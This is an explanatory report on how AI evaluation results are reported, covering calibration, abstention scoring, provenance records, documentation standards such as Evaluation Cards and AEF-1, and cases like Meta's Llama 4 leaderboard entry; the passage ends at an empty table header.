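# Reporting AI evaluation results: calibration, abstention and provenance

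## Why accuracy alone cannot justify deploying a model

Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish test results when they release a new model. Most of these results are accuracy scores, which give the share of test questions the model answered correctly. Researchers have proposed several additions to these scores, and this report covers three of them. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its correctness. Abstention is declining to answer a question because the model does not know the answer or because nobody could know it. Provenance is the record of exactly what evaluators tested, how they tested it, and what access they had to the model.

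### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation needs a set of questions, a model, a grader and a score. The questions often come from a public benchmark, a fixed set that many developers use so that their results can be compared. One well-known benchmark, GPQA, has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right. The grader marks each answer correct, wrong or abstained. It can be a few lines of code for multiple-choice questions, but for free-form answers it is often a second language model and sometimes a person. The score summarizes all the marks in one number.

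An accuracy score depends on many choices about how the model is tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls these choices together the "protocol" in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The protocol covers which questions to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model, and how to grade its output. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

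The developer trains the model, runs many of the published tests and writes the system card, which is released with the model and reports its tests and risks (some developers call it a model card or model report). An evaluator is anyone who runs a test, and may work for the developer, an outside company or nonprofit, or a government institute. Regulators read the results to judge whether a model meets legal conditions. Users include businesses that build products on the model and people who read its answers. Increasingly, another program acts on the output directly, without a person reading it.

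Evaluation results influence decisions about a model at several stages. During development, staff compare checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and tend to keep those that score better. Before release, the developer compares the candidate with its predecessor, its rivals and any safety limits the company has adopted. After release, customers choose between models partly on the published scores. The scores therefore influence how models are developed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, even when selecting training data.

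People tend to claim more than even a sound test supports. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, a high GPQA score is decent evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in three sciences, but poor evidence of the general graduate-level reasoning that some developers have said it shows.

### Two models, each right 90% of the time

In a hypothetical case, an insurer wants a model to answer its staff's questions about policy terms and tests two candidates on the same 1,000 questions. Each answers 900 correctly. Model A marks 150 of its answers as doubtful, including 90 of its 100 mistakes. Model B gives every answer in the same confident tone.

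Models A and B are both 90% accurate. With Model A, a colleague who double-checks the 150 doubtful answers catches 90 errors. To catch 90 of Model B's errors, the insurer would have to check about 900 answers picked at random. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the same accuracy figure to argue that two such models are not interchangeable, since only one gives any warning of its errors.

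Calibration alone does not tell an insurer which of a model's answers to check. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. A model that is right 90% of the time could therefore attach "90% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, without showing which answers are likely to be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give a similar example of a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time. The insurer needs confidence figures that are calibrated and also differ between answers likely to be right and those likely to be wrong. It also needs to know how the figures were obtained, because different methods can give different figures for the same answer. Evaluators can use the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes, a percentage the model states, or how well repeated answers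 agree.

Now suppose that Model A declines the 150 doubtful questions instead of answering them with a mark.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy over all questions | Accuracy on attempted questions | Wrong answers with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 100 |
| Model A, marking doubtful answers | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Model A, declining doubtful questions | 840 | 10 | 150 | 84% | 98.8% | 10 |

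The model abstains on 15% of all questions (its abstention rate) and attempts the other 85% (its coverage). It is now right on nearly everything it attempts, but it scores six points below Model B on a leaderboard that ranks by plain accuracy, because 60 of the answers it withheld would have been correct and the leaderboard gives no credit for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave the safeguard out. Abstention figures can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that declines every question makes no mistakes but is no use to anyone.

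In a safety refusal, unlike an abstention, the model declines because a policy forbids the answer, whether or not the model knows it. For example, a model with no access to a clock should abstain when asked for the current time in a small town, but it should refuse a request for help with a nerve agent. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, leaves refusals to safety benchmarks on the ground that counting them as abstentions would muddle a measurement of capability. Better models will still need to abstain. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real-world questions have no available answer.

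None of these figures would help the insurer if the developer had tested a version with web search and then sold one without it, or if the 1,000 questions had leaked into the training data. A report therefore also needs provenance, which is a record of the model version, the data, the settings, the grader, who ran the test and what access they had. Provenance also helps readers judge whether the calibration figures are reliable. Researchers at Princeton found wrong entries in the answer key of a customer-service benchmark. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that confidently solved one of the affected tasks looked overconfident because the key marked it wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that measured self-knowledge improved for almost every agent when the researchers removed the known errors.

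### Why the stage of training matters

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Post-training is everything that follows, and developers combine several methods:

- Imitation of examples: the model learns to reproduce good answers that people or other models have written.
- Preference training: people, or a model standing in for them, choose between rival answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they chose.
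- Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming many times over, and a program rewards the attempts that come out right.
- Distillation: a model, usually a smaller one, trains on the output of a stronger one.

Training after pretraining can change a model's confidence without visibly reducing its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note in their literature review that models fresh from pretraining are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later training hurts calibration even where accuracy improves. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that this may be partly because the people who supply preference data often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Rewards for checkable answers are also flawed, because an attempt that ends in "I don't know" typically earns nothing.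 A calibration figure for one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the version that customers get.

### Where the proposals came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; presented in January 2019) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record that names the builder and version, states the intended uses, describes the test data and breaks down the results by groups of people. In one worked example, when a smile detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. A single overall score would have hidden this difference.

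The model card template from Mitchell and colleagues already covers some provenance. Its "confidence" entry refers to the statistical margin around a score, not the model's confidence in an answer. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that cards would soon be standard enough to prevent misleading results. They suggested outside audits as one complement.

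Model cards were developed around narrow systems such as that smile detector. *EvalCards* (2025) reviewed them and two related formats, FactSheets for AI services and Datasheets for datasets, and concluded that they do not fully meet the reporting needs of general-purpose models.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists what a reader should learn about any test: who ran it, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It scores 20 evaluation reports on leading systems, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access, and 0.15 for selection and payment. The scores measure only disclosure, so a badly run test would score well if its report fully disclosed these details.

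Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, did something similar by software and on a far larger scale, pulling together about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that a second evaluator would need in order to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result at all. Some settings may well exist in documents that the software did not read, but a reader comparing scores across these sources faces much the same gap. ("Provenance" is narrower in their usage. It covers who reported a score and what risks the benchmark carries, with the test settings under a separate heading.)

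In 1950, Glenn Brier published a way to score weather forecasters' probabilities, and in 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should decline to decide. Language model developers have made little use of this work on confidence and abstention in their release documents, though OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed how preference training affected calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for similar results in later reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

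Three papers from 2026 propose remedies, and they differ in where they would apply the pressure. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, so that each question tells the model what an error costs or what an abstention earns. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would leave the main score alone and print a calibration score next to it, with reviewers treating its absence as a flaw in method. Ravikumar asks for a package of four changes:

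- benchmarks that score correct, wrong and abstained as three separate outcomes
- abstention rates reported as a primary figure
- results broken down by type of question, including questions on which abstaining is the correct response
- compulsory calibration metrics

Ravikumar credits earlier work with the individual pieces and claims only the combination as new. There is good reason to combine them. A model that answers only when it is confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone, so calibration figures cannot be compared unless coverage is reported with them. Abstention rates can also mislead. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports experiments on open models in which one added instruction made a model abstain more often, but its abstentions still did not follow the confidence threshold stated in the question. This threshold is the probability of being right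 above which answering scores better on average than abstaining.

### Whether any standard requires all three

As of early December 2026, no adopted standard appears to require calibration, abstention and provenance together, so anyone who asks for all three is combining separate proposals. Ravikumar's package is the most complete on confidence and abstention, but none of its four items requires provenance. The proposal by Ghosh and colleagues shows what a developer has left out but deliberately enforces nothing.

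Official guidance is most developed on provenance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, and invited comments on them until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers sharing evaluation details and data but, according to Princeton University's comment, had nothing on asking a model for its confidence and comparing that with its results.

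The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft. It tells evaluators who refine a protocol as they go to document every change, the reason for it and its effect. The calibration it tells them to check is the grader's. It does not cover interpreting results or testing refusals.

Technical standards to support the EU's AI Act are arriving piecemeal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that one on quality management, which deals with how a company organises its work, became applicable on 14 October 2026. Calibration would fit more naturally in a standard on accuracy and robustness. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, the catalogue entry for that standard's Serbian counterpart, lists it as a draft whose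 comment period closed on 6 January 2026.

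## Recording what was tested, by whom and under what conditions

A good provenance record lets a reader judge whether a score applies to the model on sale, and lets an outsider repeat the test. There is no agreed list of what the record should contain, but combining the main proposals gives thirteen fields, which cover the model as the evaluators ran it, the test, and the evaluators.

### The model as tested

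The record starts with the checkpoint, identified by a name that always refers to the same version. For example, customers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which is one dated version in the GPT-5 product line. If a report gives only the product name, customers cannot tell whether the tested model is the one they are using.

The next item to record is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or customer puts before every user's message. One added instruction can make a model abstain more often, so an abstention rate measured with the developer's system prompt may not hold for a customer who writes a different one. The format of the questions can also affect results. *EvalCards* includes a sample card for OLMo 2, an open model, that reports a score of 85.1 on a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the card gives no score for prompts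 without them. Anyone who compared the 85.1 with another model's score without examples would be comparing results from two different tests.

The tools field lists anything the model could use besides its memory, such as web search or a calculator. An abstention can be correct or incorrect depending on the tools available. For example, a model with a clock should give the current time instead of abstaining. For agents, the record also needs to include the harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its tool calls and stops it at a limit.

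Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and the maximum answer length. If the maximum is too low, the answer may end before the model reaches its conclusion, and the grader will mark it wrong even if the model could have solved the question. Temperature also affects calibration figures when the evaluator measures confidence by agreement between repeated answers. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it will appear confident about almost everything.

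Developers usually put safeguards around a model, including filters that block dangerous requests. A poor score on a virology test may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that a filter blocked its answers. For this reason, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, asks developers for two versions of a model: one as close as possible to what customers will get, and one without safety filters or safety training. Readers need to know which version produced each score.

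Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into bringing out a model's full ability. A low score after one afternoon with one prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because more work might have revealed it. Trying twenty prompts on the test questions and publishing the best result overstates the model's ability, because part of the gain will be luck. Evaluators should record how many prompts they tried, on which questions, and how long they spent.

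### The test

A single benchmark name often covers several different tests. Ghosh and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems, to a test run by the company Artificial Analysis. That test used MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems, while another developer's "MATH" score may come from the full set. The record should therefore include the version of the test and the split (the portion of the questions used).

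Overlap with training data is harder to document. Public benchmarks are online and developers train on web text, so a model may have seen the questions and even the answers, in which case its score partly measures memory. Leaked questions would also make the calibration and abstention results look better, because a model that has memorised an answer is likely to give it correctly and confidently rather than abstain.

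One way to detect leakage is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models showed little drop. Because the drop varies so much, leakage is worth measuring separately for each model.

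Evaluators can also reduce the risk in advance. SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and compares each model's results on these with its results on the rest. It also puts canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text, into its test files and searches for tasks that have leaked. It gives developers only overall statistics so that they cannot tune a model to particular tasks. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a programme that tests volunteered models on data their developers have not seen. A developer that uses a public benchmark can at least report when the questions were published, when its training data ends and how it searched for matches.

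The grader field gives the name and version of whatever marked the answers, its instructions, and how often human checkers disagreed with its marks on a sample. If the grader is wrong on 3% of answers, a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The number of runs matters because models are partly random. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the same input can produce different outputs because of the model version, its settings or chance. If a report omits the number of runs, its score could be the best of ten. However, repeating the runs does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, which is about two percentage points either way for a score of 90% on 1,000 questions.

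### The evaluators

The simplest remaining field is who ran the test. A developer knows its own model best and can test it most thoroughly, but it also decides which results to publish.

Payment can influence an outside evaluator as well. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small organisations and so risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess. Readers can't see this dependence if the record names the evaluator but not the funder.

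Access covers which version of the model the evaluators could use, how much of its internals they could inspect, and how much time and computing power they had. An evaluator who reports "no dangerous capability found" after three days with the public version has weaker evidence than one who reports the same after a month with an unfiltered version. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 20 evaluation reports they examined described the evaluators' resources. Of the 21 laws, guidelines and company policies they examined, 2 called for this information.

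### How Evaluation Cards find the gaps

Evaluation Cards, which Ghosh and colleagues released in June 2026, automatically check published results for missing fields. The results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public collection launched in February 2026. Its converters put the output of widely used testing software into this format, which has fields for the settings and for whether the developer or someone else ran the test. Evaluation Cards combine these files with benchmark descriptions and compute four signals.

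The reproducibility signal shows whether a record lacks a setting that someone would need in order to repeat the test. For a result r and a set of required fields f, the formula is:

G(r) = 1 − ∏ pop(f, r)

The term pop(f, r) is 1 if record r contains field f and 0 if it does not, and ∏ multiplies these values together. If any required field is missing, the product is 0 and G is 1, which flags the result. The June paper requires only temperature and maximum output length, plus three fields for agents: the harness, the plan for the test and its limits. For example, a result that gives its temperature but not its maximum output length has G = 1 − (1 × 0) = 1.

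The remaining signals work as follows:

- Completeness is the average score over 28 documentation fields for a benchmark. A field with four parts, two of them filled in, counts as 0.5.
- Provenance shows whether the developer, an outsider or both together reported a result, whether anyone else reported it too, and which risks the benchmark is associated with.
- Comparability flags two scores for the same model and test if they differ by more than 5% of the scale. Scores of 0.71 and 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 would trigger it.

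The last of these does not account for chance. On a 100-question test, two honest evaluators could easily get scores more than five points apart.

Ghosh and colleagues checked 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks. Only 3.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric had every required setting recorded. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%, and every agent result lacked the plan and the limits. The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or about 3 of the 28 fields.

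Developers' own reports were the least informative. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records included none.

Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but it suggests that missing settings have practical consequences. Almost every result was reported by a single party, though usually not the developer. Developer-only reporting was most common for tests of agents, at 15.1%, and was 0.8% for safety tests.

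The June check is easy to pass, since a report could state two numbers and leave out everything else. By November 2026 the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, a guide from the group behind the project, described a stricter check with eight items:

- randomness settings
- reasoning budget
- output length
- harness
- harness version
- handling of long contexts
- portion of the test used
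- number of attempts

Some items apply only to certain kinds of test, so a plain question-and-answer result can omit agent settings without failing. The items still do not include the system prompt. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* reports that about 3% of scores have complete setup documentation.

### EvalCards, Audit Cards and AEF-1

Despite the similar name, EvalCards is a separate proposal. Each card is a short summary that the developer writes at release and displays wherever people find the model. The cards are meant to be "easy to write", "easy to understand" and "hard to miss", and developers choose their own benchmarks. A card lists the languages and types of input tested, then gives each score with the ability it is meant to measure, the metric and the style of prompt. It has no dedicated field for who ran the tests or who paid for them.

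Audit Cards document the evaluators' side of an evaluation. Staufer and colleagues ask evaluators to report six kinds of context, from their identity to the review of their work, and to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. One useful item is the obsolescence criteria, the changes to a model that would make the results out of date. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues surveyed gave any.

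AEF-1 goes further by setting conditions for the evaluation itself. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published this standard and checklist in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, says in *Governance* that it founded and chairs the forum. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, describes how it applies the standard. It reports which configurations it could use and whether its access was sufficient. It accepts payment for some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the result. Developers see its report before publication and can identify confidential information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redaction affects the conclusions.

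| | EvalCards | Audit Cards | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who completes it | The developer | Any evaluator, inside or outside the company | An outside evaluator |
| What it mainly covers | Scores, metrics and prompts | The context of the evaluation | Access, independence, methods and redactions |
| What it asks for | Disclosure | Disclosure with reasons | Minimum conditions as well as disclosure |

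None of them replaces the others. An EvalCard can show exactly how a developer prompted a model without giving any reason to trust the developer, while an evaluator who meets AEF-1's conditions could still use a poor test. (STREAM, another standard, deals with tests for dangerous capabilities.)

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1's rules on independence, arguing that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it cannot stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces ties between many of the forum's twelve member organisations and the AI industry through their staff and funders.

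These ties suggest what a record should disclose, though they do not show that any particular finding is wrong. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern and that have no other significant business with them. It also asks evaluators to disclose their methods, their access and the broader terms of the work. A good record would also disclose recent employment, pending job offers and funders' investments.

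### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement cited a rating of 1417, which put Meta second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But the rating belonged to a different model, which the announcement called an "experimental chat version". Meta stated in a note under a chart that it had optimised this version for conversation.

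LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred, and it updated its rules. It also added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

A careful reader could tell that the tested model was experimental, since the leaderboard listed it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But the announcement lacked a plain statement next to the score that the public could not get this version. A completed checkpoint field would have supplied that statement.

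*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published later that month, found that LMArena let some developers test several variants privately and then publish only the score they preferred. The study identified 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Suppose chance moves each rating up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed the study's conclusions and said that a developer that submits fewer variants than another has not been treated unfairly. New votes after release would gradually correct the part of the gain that is due to luck, but not the part that comes from tuning a variant to voters' tastes. In either case, readers need to know how many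 variants the developer tried, and few announcements include that number.

### Changes after release

An accurate record of an evaluation can be out of date a month later. Developers can retrain a model, rewrite its system prompt, adjust its filters or send some requests to a different model without changing the name that customers use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent updates" for undisclosed changes that affect users, and examines whether an outsider could tell if the model on sale is the one in the published safety tests.

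The study covered nine developers that sell access to their own models and seven companies that host models. One researcher scored each developer on 29 questions, using its public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores measure what companies disclose, not how often models change in secret.

Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request dated versions, but the card does not identify which of them OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest, because its card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that the evaluations used the final released version, but some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from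 several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

The same name can refer to different models over time. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months. The company announced these changes, but a customer who relied on an early test and never read the release notes would have been using a different model from the one tested.

The same model can also differ between sellers. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own service does not have. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly in April 2026, but Amazon listed it until September. Together AI was the only host to publish the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers.

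Replicate, another host, identifies versions better by labeling each with a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes if the files do. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the host is still serving the same version. Elsewhere, customers have to rely on the developer's word or test the model again, but six of the nine developers had terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read as forbidding it.

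Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, a large shift in capability or in refusals would require a new evaluation, while a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Developers would also have to log any change to components such as system prompts and filters. The thresholds are only illustrative, and a developer could keep its model steady on the chosen test questions while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere. An evaluator can start more simply by listing the changes that would make a result out of date and regularly rerunning a few of the questions.

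### A completed record

The following record is for the hypothetical insurer's test of the version of Model A that marks its doubtful answers. It has the thirteen fields, plus the result and the conditions under which it expires.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | model-a-2026-09-14, requested by its dated name; tested 5–6 October 2026 |
| System prompt | 180 words, attached in full; tells the model to mark doubtful answers |
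| Tools | None; each prompt includes the text of the relevant policy |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; maximum 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer; no answer reached the maximum |
| Safeguards | On, as sold; they blocked no questions |
| Elicitation effort | Three system prompts tried on 100 separate practice questions; two working days; no extra training |
| Test version and split | Staff policy questions, version 1.2; all 1,000 questions |
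| Overlap with training data | Questions written in August 2026 and never published; the policies are public and may be in the training data; the developer has not used the questions or scores in training |
| Grader | A language model, version and instructions attached; two claims handlers rechecked 200 marks and disagreed with 4 |
| Number of runs | Five, all reported: 896, 903, 900, 898 and 903 correct |
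| Who ran it | The insurer's data team; one member worked for the developer until 2025 |
| Who paid | The insurer; the developer gave $500 of free usage before the test, with no conditions |
| Access | Ordinary customer access, including token probabilities; no access to the weights or to a version without safeguards |
| Result | 90% accuracy, averaged over the five runs; margin of about two points either way from the choice of questions |
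| Expires when | The checkpoint, system prompt or filters change, or accuracy falls below 85% on the 200 questions that the insurer reruns each month |

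## Counting and scoring the questions a model declines to answer

The insurer's record reports a single accuracy figure, which works because the model attempted every question. If a model sometimes declines, the record needs more detail. Evaluators have to decide what counts as declining and how many points a declined question should earn compared with a wrong answer.

### Abstentions, safety refusals and partial answers

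Besides abstentions and safety refusals, evaluators must also handle partial answers, in which a model gives only the part of the answer it has. Of these, Ravikumar would score only abstentions, and treats partial answers as an open problem for long texts and conversations, where a model's confidence can change from one sentence to the next.

Mixing refusals with abstentions distorts the results however the evaluator scores them. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 questions. If the evaluator counts these as abstentions, the model gets credit for recognizing questions it can't answer, even though it might have answered all 100 correctly. Counting them as errors makes the model appear unable to answer them.

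Evaluators faced this problem with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so its published score blends the two models' results. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A buyer choosing a model for a biology laboratory needs that refusal count, which neither a blended score nor an abstention rate would provide.

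Evaluators need written rules for grading partial answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that has a separate grade for them. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is wrong. Hedged guesses are harder to classify. A model asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy might reply that it does not know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grading instructions count this as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer. Another evaluator could reasonably give it some credit.

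The same instructions put refusals and admissions of ignorance under one label, so the benchmark's abstention count can include some safety refusals. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark with another label, "unknown", for cases where the grader cannot tell whether an answer matches the key, so it reflects the grader's doubt and not the model's. Evaluators can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the grader's instructions and separate counts of correct, partly correct, wrong, abstained and refused answers, which readers can combine as they wish.

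### Three outcomes and the figures built on them

For short factual questions, most evaluators reduce these categories to three outcomes: correct, wrong and abstained. SimpleQA, a 2024 benchmark of such questions, uses these three outcomes. OpenAI used it to compare two of its small models, GPT-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini. The top three rows of this table are OpenAI's results, and the rest are calculated from them.

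| Figure | Calculation | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention rate | abstained ÷ all questions | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | attempted ÷ all questions | 48% | 99% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | correct ÷ attempted | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model, but it is also wrong nearly three times as often. An evaluator has to decide how heavily to penalize errors before saying which model is better overall.

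### The confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the average score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering pays when this is more than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying out gives p + pL > L, and therefore

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. A few values show how it rises with the price of an error:

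| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 90% |

With L = 0, which is ordinary accuracy scoring, any guess is worth making. OpenAI's example is a question about someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while declining to answer scores zero. With L = 1/3, a blind guess on a four-option question has an expected score of zero, the same as declining to answer.

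Under C. K. Chow's 1970 rule, a model should answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold. If C, W and A are the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, the threshold is (A − W) / (C − W), so the rule applies even when errors don't have a negative score. If a correct answer earns one point, a benchmark that gives half a point for abstaining and nothing for an error has the same 50% threshold as one that gives nothing for abstaining and deducts one point for an error (L = 1). Both benchmarks rank models in the same order.

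The insurer's Model A would have answered 60 of the 150 doubtful questions it declined correctly, or 40%, and the other 90 incorrectly. Declining them raises the score only if the threshold is above 40%, which means the penalty for a wrong answer must be more than two thirds of the credit for a correct one. An insurer should prefer the version that declines if it expects a wrong answer about a policy to do more than two thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good.

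### The two OpenAI models rescored

If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses L points, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. The scores are equal when 49L = 2, or L ≈ 0.04. At any larger penalty, GPT-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, scores higher. The threshold is this low because o4-mini attempted 51 more questions per 100 but got only two more right.

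At L = 1, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. Both are below the always-abstain baseline, which is the score of zero a model would get by never answering. A model beats this baseline exactly when its accuracy on attempted questions is higher than the threshold. GPT-5-thinking-mini does so up to a threshold of 46% (L ≈ 0.85), and o4-mini only up to 24% (L = 0.32). A negative score means only that, on questions like these and with that penalty for errors, a user would be better off with no answers than with every answer the model chose to give.

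### Ravikumar's proposal

Ravikumar asks for four changes based on this threshold. Benchmarks would rank models by the score just described. They would also publish the score for a range of thresholds (a sweep), because no single penalty for errors suits creative writing, legal advice and medicine. Readers could then look up the ranking for the penalty that suits their own work. The sweep covers every sensible way of assigning points, because the ranking depends only on the threshold.

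A sweep rescores answers the model has already given. It doesn't show how the model would behave if the question stated the penalty for an error, as in an open rubric. It also doesn't show how well the model ranks its own answers by reliability, which requires a confidence figure for each answer.

Ravikumar's breakdown by type of question is easiest to apply to questions where abstaining is certainly correct, which benchmark authors can already write and score. It is much harder to say when a model should abstain on a factual question that has an answer, because that depends on what the model knows. Until someone solves that problem, Ravikumar suggests grouping questions by subject or difficulty and checking whether abstention differs between languages or groups of people.

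Calibration measures such as the Brier score would help check the abstentions. If a model's confidence is badly calibrated, the questions it declines aren't reliably the ones where its chance of being right is below the threshold, however often it abstains.

The answer key also has to be right. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, that found errors in 6.49% of questions on average and in 57% of the virology questions. On a faulty question, a model that repeats the key's mistake gets a point, while one that sensibly abstains gets zero.

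To show that the scoring matters, Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. These results are long out of date, so the table illustrates the method, not current standings. Ravikumar calculated the scores for L = 1 and L = 2, and the scores in the L = 0.5 column were calculated with the same formula.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
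|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
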